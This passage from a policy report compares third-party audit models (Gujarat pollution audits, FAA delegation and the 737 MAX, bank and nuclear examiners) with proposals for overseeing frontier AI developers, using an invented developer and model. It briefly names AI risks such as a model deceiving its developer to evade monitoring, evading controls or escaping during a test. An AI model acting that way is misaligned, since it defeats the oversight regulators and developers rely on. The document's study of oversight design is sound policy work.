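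Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, to roughly 5 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from honest firms joining the new scheme.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28 per cent reduction. The size of this effect is less certain than the effect on honesty. It came mainly from water pollution, and it was about half as large when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings.

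The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

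### Four changes in one package

Each plant under the new rules got the lottery, the central payment, the rechecks and the bonuses together, so the experiment cannot show how much each would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues combined them deliberately, because their sample was too small to test the changes separately and they expected some to fail alone. An auditor who was paid more but not rechecked could keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business.

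The evidence about the bonuses is weaker. Pollution readings under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. However, the researchers did not randomise the timing, so some other change at the turn of the year could have caused the jump.

Gujarat extended random assignment and fixed fees to the whole state in 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 2019 the state had still not introduced the on-site rechecks, and officials were reading the audit reports themselves. The experiment did not measure how well this partial version works. Two other states considered the model but made no changes.

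India's 2025 national audit rules also assign auditors at random and forbid them from having financial ties with the plant, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules leave the method of payment to later government guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

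### Assigning auditors to AI developers

A government could assign Calder's auditor and set the fee, perhaps with money from a pooled fund. This would help even if only two or three auditors were qualified, because the auditor would not depend on Calder for its next contract and so could be strict. With so few auditors, the threat of disqualification would be much weaker than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were active in the first year and more wanted to join the new scheme than it could use.

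Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for more than a year, since learning a client's books is expensive. An AI auditor also has to learn how a developer trains, stores and monitors its models, and every change of auditor gives more outsiders access to the developer's secrets. The compromise in accounting is to keep the firm but change the people who lead the audit. This seems reasonable for AI too, provided that somebody outside the firm also checks its work. Rotation is not enough, since Gujarat limited assignments to three years and auditors still filed false reports.

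The field is so small that the organisations best able to audit Calder may be the ones that have built tests for it, and strict limits on consulting would exclude them. Brundage and colleagues recommend limits on other paid work and a waiting period before people who leave a developer can audit it. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, they suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical jobs as subcontractors, but not lead the audit. A public register of financial ties would cost little and let outsiders judge the remaining conflicts.

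### Checking an AI auditor's work

The rechecks in Gujarat worked because two people can measure pollution in the same way. Some AI tests can also be repeated. A second team could give Heron, Calder's model, the same practice networks and tools and count how many networks it broke into. But if two assessors disagree about whether Calder's safeguards are adequate, there is no correct measurement to check their judgements against, so a bonus for accuracy would reward the first assessor for agreeing with the second.

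Planted faults could help with this. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could have Calder disable part of the filter in a contained test version of Heron without telling the auditor. If the auditor missed the fault, the regulator would learn of a weakness in the auditing before anyone got hurt. Finding it would show only that the auditor can find that kind of fault, so the regulator would need new ones regularly.

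The PCAOB's method is also useful where failures are rare, because its inspectors check whether the auditor had enough evidence when it signed, without waiting for the company to collapse. An inspector of AI auditors could ask to see the logs behind a finding that Heron's filter was strong. If the testers had never tried splitting an attack across several accounts, the finding would be deficient even if no criminal had tried it. This would require agreement on the minimum evidence for each kind of conclusion, which experts could probably reach sooner than agreement on how safe a model has to be.

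Honest audits may still change little if developers expect no penalty for ignoring them, as could happen under the FRONTIER Act. Even though Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, plants just over the pollution limit mostly carried on as before.

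## Anthropic's proposals and the SAFE AI Act outline

Anthropic wants outside evaluators to examine frontier models and the government to be able to block a release based on what they find. The company has put forward three versions of this plan: a policy framework in June 2026, a draft bill that leaked in October, and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 30 November. The versions differ on how dangerous a model must be before the government can block its release, and on whether an agency or a judge should decide. In November, three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of a similar bill, the SAFE AI Act.

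### The June framework

Anthropic had supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. In June Amodei said that stricter laws might have imposed pointless requirements while missing the real dangers, because nobody yet knew what form those dangers would take. He now thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft.

*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer that passes the compute threshold could qualify through spending alone, whereas the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers also require revenue.

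The framework covers the four risks on Amodei's list: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. A developer would publish a report on all four at least every six months, describing what its models can do, which threats it is tracking and how much risk remains after its safeguards. It would cover every model the developer offers to customers, plus any substantially riskier model it uses internally. Readers of the public version should be able to reach about the same conclusion as someone who had seen everything. That may be hard for biological weapons, where the most persuasive evidence is often too dangerous to publish.

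Developers would also have 15 days to report critical incidents to the government, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. Critical incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control that injures or kills somebody, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could have argued that none of these had happened.

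Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start working with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to questions about risks and safeguards. It would publish a review covering the quality of the report's reasoning, whether the redactions were justified, and any disagreement with the main conclusions. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information, such as a model's architecture, but the developer could not otherwise control what the evaluator published. OpenAI had more control over METR's July investigation because OpenAI set the scope.

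Anthropic acknowledges that a mature field of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. It suggests that governments write standards for evaluators, explore licensing them and perhaps arrange pooled funding. To stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, much as researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat.

### What would let the agency act

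Under the main enforcement option in the June framework, a government agency could act against a developer in four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from its models as deployed, even with their safeguards on.

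The agency could pursue fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could also restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic suggests several ways to prevent abuse of this power. One is to bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's danger. An official who disliked Calder, the invented developer, could not block its model Heron merely by calling it dangerous. But if Calder's evaluator wrongly concluded that Heron was safe, the agency could not block it based on its own tests either. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time or access.

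Another option is to make the agency go to court for any fine or ban. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose a temporary order that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic presented these as choices legislators could combine, so in June it had not committed to either courts or agencies as the final authority.

### The October bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the bill represents the proposals in its June framework. However, the bill was weaker than the framework in several important respects.

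To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). No other federal department or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

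Suppose an evaluator finds that Heron could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but nobody is known to be trying. Under the June framework, this could count as a significant risk, and the agency could seek a ban. Under the October bill, Commerce would also have to show that the danger was imminent, which might be impossible until somebody started work on a weapon.

Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence but would register with Commerce and certify their own qualifications. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Bullock had predicted a race to the bottom among auditors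 in Illinois, and expected evaluators under this bill to compete in the same way, by being cheap and undemanding.

The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. In June Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only if federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. The October rules did not meet that condition. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would not do, according to Hashim.

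Hashim argues that all this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law. Hashim also says the bill improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including good rules on company security and ways to deal with containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino also suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

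### The November essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and broader measures to control the pace of development. He still opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

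A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would then test frontier models. Other evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as the company described. At Calder, they might notice engineers using the unfiltered version of Heron every day, which an outsider with a list of questions might not think to ask about. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

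The government could block releases, internal use or training that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A well-defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Including training is important because an unreleased model can still escape during a test or be stolen.

The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. During that time, nobody could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. If the wait for Heron began on 1 March, Calder's researchers could not use it to help build a successor until at least 30 April, or 30 May if the wait were 90 days. Evaluators could use that time to look for problems that Heron might pass on to its successor. The wait would not by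 itself stop Calder from selling Heron to the public.

Somebody would have to decide which uses counted as improving a future model. Amodei notes that AI companies have used models for years for mundane work such as writing code to filter data. A ban on all such work could halt much of a laboratory's engineering, while a narrow ban would be easy to get around. Evaluators inside the company would be better placed than outsiders to judge which uses counted, but they would still need a written rule.

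Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, and Lifland stresses that the numbers are very uncertain. Anthropic has promised to try a voluntary 14-day wait. If applied throughout a period of rapid automation, that wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of white-collar work by about four.

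### Where the three versions differ

| | June framework | October bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Independent evaluators, possibly licensed | Registered evaluators without a licence | Government or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside companies |
| Grounds for blocking | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | An unacceptable risk to the public |
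| Who decides | An agency or a court | A federal court | The government, through an administrative process |
| What the government could stop | New releases and, in extreme cases, models already in use | Release or use | Release, internal use or training |
| State laws | Overridden only by equally strong federal rules | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Free to go further in most areas |

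The November essay answers most of the criticism of the October bill. It restores licensing for private testers, no longer limits blocking to imminent dangers and treats federal law mainly as a minimum. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also writes that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits when they fail to take reasonable care.

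But Amodei calls the plan "an early outline", and a bill would have to define terms that the essay can leave general, such as "unacceptable risk". A developer and a regulator could disagree for months about whether a 1 per cent chance of a serious attack qualified.

### The SAFE AI Act outline

On 19 November Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California), Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) and Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. The act would require developers of frontier models to write safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

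Maloy said developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and that outsiders would check their work. This suggests a review before release, though Maloy did not say developers would have to pass one. Violations would bring civil penalties. The government would also have "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

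The word "immediate" makes this power sound closer to the October bill than to the November essay. The power might not cover a model that could help somebody build a weapon next year. Civil penalties could still give that model's developer a reason to fix the problem, if the final bill requires adequate safeguards and not just a published framework.

The sponsors reject the October approach to state law. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. A developer might then face several sets of audits, but California would not lose its current rules while a new federal office was still hiring, as it could under the FRONTIER Act.

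In their announcement, the sponsors did not name the agency that would use the emergency power, or say who would choose and pay the outside reviewers. Those details will largely determine how independent the reviews are. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts and working with the relevant committees. The bill will almost certainly have to wait for the next Congress.

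### Whether a court or an agency should block a model

The Commerce Department's June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came without a specific explanation, is the best argument for involving a court. A judge would have required the government to produce evidence and given the company a chance to answer it. This protection matters most to a company that has quarrelled with the administration, as Anthropic has. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the October bill shows that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone.

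The October bill would give developers much stronger protection than a 
chance to be heard. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, so the government would have to prove its case from the beginning. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the bill does not require the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

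The burden of proof is especially important because nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk reliably, and when the evidence is poor, whoever has to prove the case is likely to lose. A drug company must prove its medicine is safe, while the October bill would make the government prove that a model is dangerous. Lifland expects disputed judgements under any system, but would still give the government blocking power, because companies cannot be trusted to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

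A court case also takes time. Suppose Heron earns Calder $10 million a day and a judge needs 30 days to decide. Calder loses $300 million in sales if an agency can stop the model first and turns out to be wrong, but the public is exposed to the danger for a month if the agency has to wait and turns out to be right. Anthropic's June framework would let officials act quickly with temporary orders and require a judge's approval for longer ones. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders also let officials act first, but the developer has to bring the challenge. The June version seems better because the government would have to defend every order it wanted to keep in force.

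Courts can do less about an official who refuses to act. Under the October bill, only Commerce could ask for an order, so a secretary who favoured a developer could protect it by doing nothing, and states could not step in. The June framework would require the agency to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike, but somebody would need the right to sue if it did not. Published evaluations would at least make favouritism easier to see.

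### The charge of regulatory capture

When a company drafts the law that will govern it, people reasonably suspect regulatory capture, the economists' term for rules that serve the companies they govern. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. In December, Axios' *AI leaders beg* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

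The June framework would exempt most start-ups. A company would have no duties until it trained a very large model and either earned $500 million or spent $1 billion on research in a year, by which time it could probably afford an evaluator. The exemption would reduce the risk that strict rules help established companies, which can spread the cost of evaluators and reports over large revenues.

The waiting period is harder to judge. If it applied only to models more capable than any already in use, the leading company would have to wait while its rivals caught up. If it applied to any model much better than its developer's previous one, every developer would have to wait and the leader would probably stay ahead, which would make Sacks's charge stronger.

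Safety advocates have almost the opposite worry, that Anthropic wants rules too weak to restrain it. The October bill supports their suspicion better than Sacks's. Its unlicensed evaluators and the heavy burden of proof it places on the government would do little to hold back Anthropic's competitors, but would protect Anthropic from strict auditors and hostile officials.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while calling for a slowdown. In a newsletter about the same article, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison between METR's monitoring of Anthropic and the supervision of banks. Bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, which a voluntary monitor cannot do.

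Karpf was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay in which Amodei (2026) acknowledged that his support for regulation had already brought accusations of regulatory capture. The November plan meets part of Karpf's objection, because it would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model. Anthropic would still have a conflict of interest, because it would benefit from influencing how Congress defined an unacceptable risk or a qualified evaluator.

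Congress would find it hard to write workable rules without technical advice from developers, but it can reduce their influence by comparing their drafts with bills they did not write. When Anthropic's bill leaked, critics could point to the licences and emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act, and within days the company promised to rewrite part of its own bill.

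## Aircraft certification and delegation to manufacturers

Amodei wants Congress to model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground unsafe aircraft. The FAA has much more power than any American AI testing body, but employees of Boeing and other manufacturers make many of the safety findings on its behalf. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, showed how badly this arrangement can fail.

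### From a design to an aircraft in service

A new airliner needs three kinds of certificate (Elias 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). One of these, the type certificate, covers the design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets each one, for example by calculation, a laboratory test or a test flight. For new features that existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes "special conditions" meant to make the design as safe as designs the existing rules do cover. The FAA has relied more on special conditions as flight controls have become more automated.

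A production certificate lets a manufacturer build the approved design once the FAA has reviewed its factories and quality control. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. Manufacturers need an experimental certificate for research flights, but no American law required similar permission for OpenAI's prototype.

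The rules are strictest for aeroplanes that weigh more than 19,000 pounds or have at least 20 seats. A powered ultralight under 254 pounds needs no certificate. Weight is as crude a measure of danger as training compute, but a weight threshold goes out of date more slowly because manufacturers cannot cut an airliner's weight to a tenth of what is usual.

Once an aircraft is in service, airlines and repair stations must report serious faults to the FAA. If the FAA finds a dangerous pattern, it can issue an airworthiness directive requiring operators to inspect, repair or replace a part, or update software. In an emergency, it can ground every aircraft of a type.

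### Why manufacturers' employees make the findings

American aviation agencies have relied on private individuals to inspect and test aircraft since the 1920s. Federal law lets the FAA delegate examinations, tests and the issuing of certificates to a "qualified private person", according to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) widened the range of tasks that companies could take on. An authorised company sets up a unit of its own employees to act for the FAA. Legally, these employees represent the FAA and are independent of the company while they do this work, though the company still pays them. The FAA can reverse their findings or withdraw their authority at any time.

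In March 2021, 13 companies could carry out type certification of their own products. Boeing could handle all three kinds of certificate. The FAA's certification service had about 1,350 staff to oversee about 1,600 manufacturers. The Seattle office that mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners had about 40 staff.

The FAA argues that delegating routine, well-established tasks frees its specialists for work that is new or critical to safety. This makes sense because the people who know most about a new flight computer usually work for the company that designed it. But the FAA depends on the manufacturer for much of the information it needs to tell which tasks are routine.

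### The 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In 2012 Boeing applied for approval of the MAX as another variant of the 737, which required only an amendment to the existing type certificate. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, affected how its nose pitched. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down in certain rare conditions.

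MCAS read the aircraft's angle from only one of two sensors. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the software pushed the nose down. When the pilots corrected this, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later.

Boeing expanded MCAS in March 2016, two months after the first test flight. In September, the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737* (Gates, 2021) reports that Boeing had not flagged MCAS as significant and that few people at the FAA knew it had been expanded. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 but did not receive a full account of how MCAS worked until January 2019, after the first crash.

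Boeing was also slow to report a fault in the alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, say that the alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft and that Boeing concealed this for more than a year. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing never formally notified the FAA but mentioned the problem in certification documents submitted in October 2017. A small oversight office could easily miss one item in such a large file.

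On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how a different crew survived the same fault on the same aircraft a day earlier, when a third pilot in the cockpit told them which switches to use. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned of it. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

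Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the acceptable limit. It expected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet if the software was not fixed. It ordered new procedures for pilots and judged that these would control the risk until July 2019. After the second crash, it did not ground the MAX until 13 March, after China and the European Union had done so. Delegation may explain why the FAA did not understand MCAS in 2017, but by the end of 2018 the agency had its own estimate of the danger and the legal power to act on it.

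Investigators disagreed about how much to blame delegation. The House committee's Democratic staff found "grossly insufficient oversight" and blamed regulatory capture. A committee set up by the transportation secretary considered delegation appropriate and concluded that treating the MAX as an entirely new design would not have made it safer. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, which did not deal adequately with new technology in old models.

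There is good evidence that Boeing's delegated staff were under pressure. In a 2016 company survey of its certification unit, almost 40 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Seven internal audits in 2018 and 2019 found no violations of the FAA's rules on such pressure, but one also found that staff lacked confidence in the process for reporting it. Employees who distrust a reporting process are unlikely to use it, so the audits are weak evidence that staff were not under undue pressure.

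In January 2021 Boeing reached an agreement with prosecutors over a charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty and much larger sums in compensation.

### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a company nominates to its certification unit and assign its own advisers to the units at large manufacturers. It must audit each unit at least once every seven years, in addition to regular inspections. Supervisors at airliner manufacturers may not interfere with the unit's work.

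Other provisions address the failures over MCAS more directly. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical details of their designs, including any software that an aircraft needs in order to handle acceptably, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The FAA may not delegate a safety assessment until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

The act also bars the FAA from rewarding employees for meeting certification deadlines, and repeals targets that Congress set in 2018 to speed up certification. The FDA, by contrast, kept its deadlines for drugs.

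Several of these changes took years to reach the FAA's handbook for delegated organisations. PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook* describes a 2025 revision that covers the approval of unit members, FAA advisers and protection from interference. According to NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), the revision will eventually shift work from individual delegates to organisations, because the FAA finds organisations more efficient to manage. The MAX crashes have therefore not reduced the FAA's reliance on companies.

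However, the FAA has kept more of the difficult work for itself. When it approved a smaller version of the MAX in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot alerts and other critical systems. The approval took almost a decade, partly because the FAA required design changes, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before such a review finished.

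### The door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit came off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight over Oregon. CBS News reports that eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries and that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that Boeing's workers had not properly documented their work on the panel, so nobody inspected it afterwards (NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*). It also found that the FAA had not dealt effectively with known record-keeping problems at Boeing (Airport Industry-News' *Boeing oversight failures cited in Alaska Airlines 737 door plug blowout*).

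The FAA took away Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so government inspectors made the final checks when this aircraft left the factory. They were independent of Boeing but still missed a fault that workers had introduced earlier and not recorded. An AI examiner who sees only a finished model could likewise miss a problem that would have been visible in the developer's training logs.

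After the accident the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It also sought a fine of $3.1 million for this and other violations, which Boeing later paid without publicity (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*). The fine is less than the FDA charges to review one new drug. The production limit probably mattered more to Boeing, at least once its factories reached it in mid-2025 (FOX 13 Seattle, *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets more than 6 years*). The FAA has since let production rise to 47 a month.

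In September 2025 the FAA began a useful check on delegated work, in which Boeing and government inspectors issued airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 in alternate weeks. After eight months the FAA concluded that the two had produced comparable findings, and in July 2026 it let Boeing issue all the certificates again (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). This suggests that Boeing's inspectors were no more lenient than the government's, but Boeing knew about the comparison, and both sets of inspectors could have missed the same hidden faults.

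FAA head Bryan Bedford said government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production (Funk, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, 2026). The door-plug accident supports that choice. In November the inspector general opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

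### Who pays for certification

The FAA's certification service cost about $260 million in 2021, or 26 times CAISI's annual allocation. Congress sets the FAA's budget. Most of the money comes from taxes on airline tickets, air freight and fuel, and the rest comes from general taxation. The aviation taxes resemble a levy, but passengers and aircraft operators pay them rather than manufacturers. Unlike drug companies, which pay the FDA a fee for each drug they submit, Boeing does not pay the FAA a fee for each design.

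Manufacturers pay for their own engineering work, test aircraft and test flights. They also pay the employees who make findings for the FAA, so delegation saves public money as well as scarce expertise. The certification service's budget is about $190,000 per employee. At that rate, replacing 100 company staff with government employees would cost taxpayers about $19 million a year. The 2020 act authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep specialists, enough for about 140 people.

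### Applying the aviation model to AI

Engineers can calculate the load on a wing and then test whether the wing can bear it, and regulators have had decades of accident reports on which to base their rules. The FAA could therefore set a numerical limit for deaths per flight hour and calculate that the MAX exceeded it. The agency still hesitated to ground the plane, and an AI regulator would have no such limit to apply.

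The scale of the danger may differ too. A crash can kill several hundred people, but the regulator learns from it about risks to the rest of the fleet. An AI catastrophe could be far larger and might come without a smaller accident first. Amodei accepts that the comparison has limits, and expects that the most powerful systems may come to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials that somebody could turn into weapons.

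The two industries are most alike in that many of the best-informed people work for the manufacturers. Boeing and Airbus sell most of the world's large airliners, and about five companies build frontier models. A small office such as CAISI would have the same reasons as the FAA to let company staff do the checking. But the FAA justifies delegation on the grounds that the tasks are routine and well established, and few tests of frontier models are either. Calder, the invented developer, could reasonably run a standard hacking test for the government if officials sometimes repeated it. Letting Calder's employees certify that a new kind of safeguard was adequate would be closer to what happened with MCAS.

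The outside testers in Amodei's proposal would avoid this problem, but they would still need Calder to tell them what it had changed since their last visit. The MAX was the twelfth variant of a 1960s design, and an international panel that reviewed its certification urged the FAA to examine the cumulative effect of changes. Small changes to Heron, Calder's model, could also be dangerous in combination, so assessors would need to review the whole system periodically.

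Some AI models are easier to withdraw than aircraft are to ground. Anthropic needed only hours to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though a developer could not do the same with an open-weight model. The MAX also shows why it is useful for more than one regulator to have the power to stop use, since foreign authorities grounded it while the FAA was still letting it fly. The European Commission could restrict an American model in Europe if US officials were reluctant to act against its developer.

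## Permanent examiners in the ARI blueprint, banks and nuclear plants

Aircraft manufacturers' own employees make many of the safety findings on new designs, but at the largest American banks and at nuclear power plants, government examiners watch the same company all year round. In its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed similar teams for AI developers. The teams would examine how a developer handles its models internally as well as what it releases.

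### What ARI proposes

The blueprint covers developers that have started training a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it has no revenue test, so a rich company with few customers could not avoid the main duties.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. The standards would cover the four risks on Amodei's list, as well as chemical, nuclear and other weapons and large-scale manipulation. The regulator could tighten them at each review but never reduce the margin of safety. ARI complains that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their own commitments or found ways around them. The rule against reducing the margin would stop that, but it could also make a bad early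 standard hard to remove, because nobody can yet measure the margin reliably.

Government staff would carry out both compliance audits and adequacy assessments. Some would test models, while a standing team examined the developer's practices. If the testers found that Heron, the model made by the invented developer Calder, had exceeded a danger threshold, the standing team could check whether Calder had done anything about it. The team could also discover that Calder had skipped a test.

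Every quarter, developers would report how far they had automated their AI research. ARI wants figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of that work's output that people review. Developers would also report any major change within four business days. Suppose Calder's engineers reviewed 40 per cent of the code that Heron wrote in one quarter and 5 per cent in the next. The second report would show a loss of oversight that no test of Heron could detect. The percentage would not show whether the engineers understood the code they approved, so ARI would also have developers report whether reviewers have enough time and information, and whether they can step in before anyone uses the work.

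### When private verifiers could take over

ARI thinks no healthy market in private verifiers (IVOs) exists yet, so government staff would do all the examinations at first. In the second phase, each developer would also choose a government-accredited IVO for each kind of risk. In the third phase, two IVOs would check compliance, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. The regulator would approve each move to the next phase separately for each kind of risk, once it had certified that enough capable IVOs existed.

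Officials would always keep the adequacy assessments and some of the compliance work, partly so that they could still judge whether an IVO had done its job. A marked difference between two reports on the same developer would trigger a review. This is a good way to catch a lenient IVO, although two examiners can miss the same problem.

Developers would pay IVOs through a fund run by the regulator, and ARI proposes capping the share of an IVO's revenue that could come from any one developer. With only five developers to examine, the cap could not be below 20 per cent unless IVOs had other business, since even an IVO that worked equally for all five would get a fifth of its income from each. ARI calls for "dedicated funding" for the government's own examiners but does not say where the money should come from.

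### The 72-hour order

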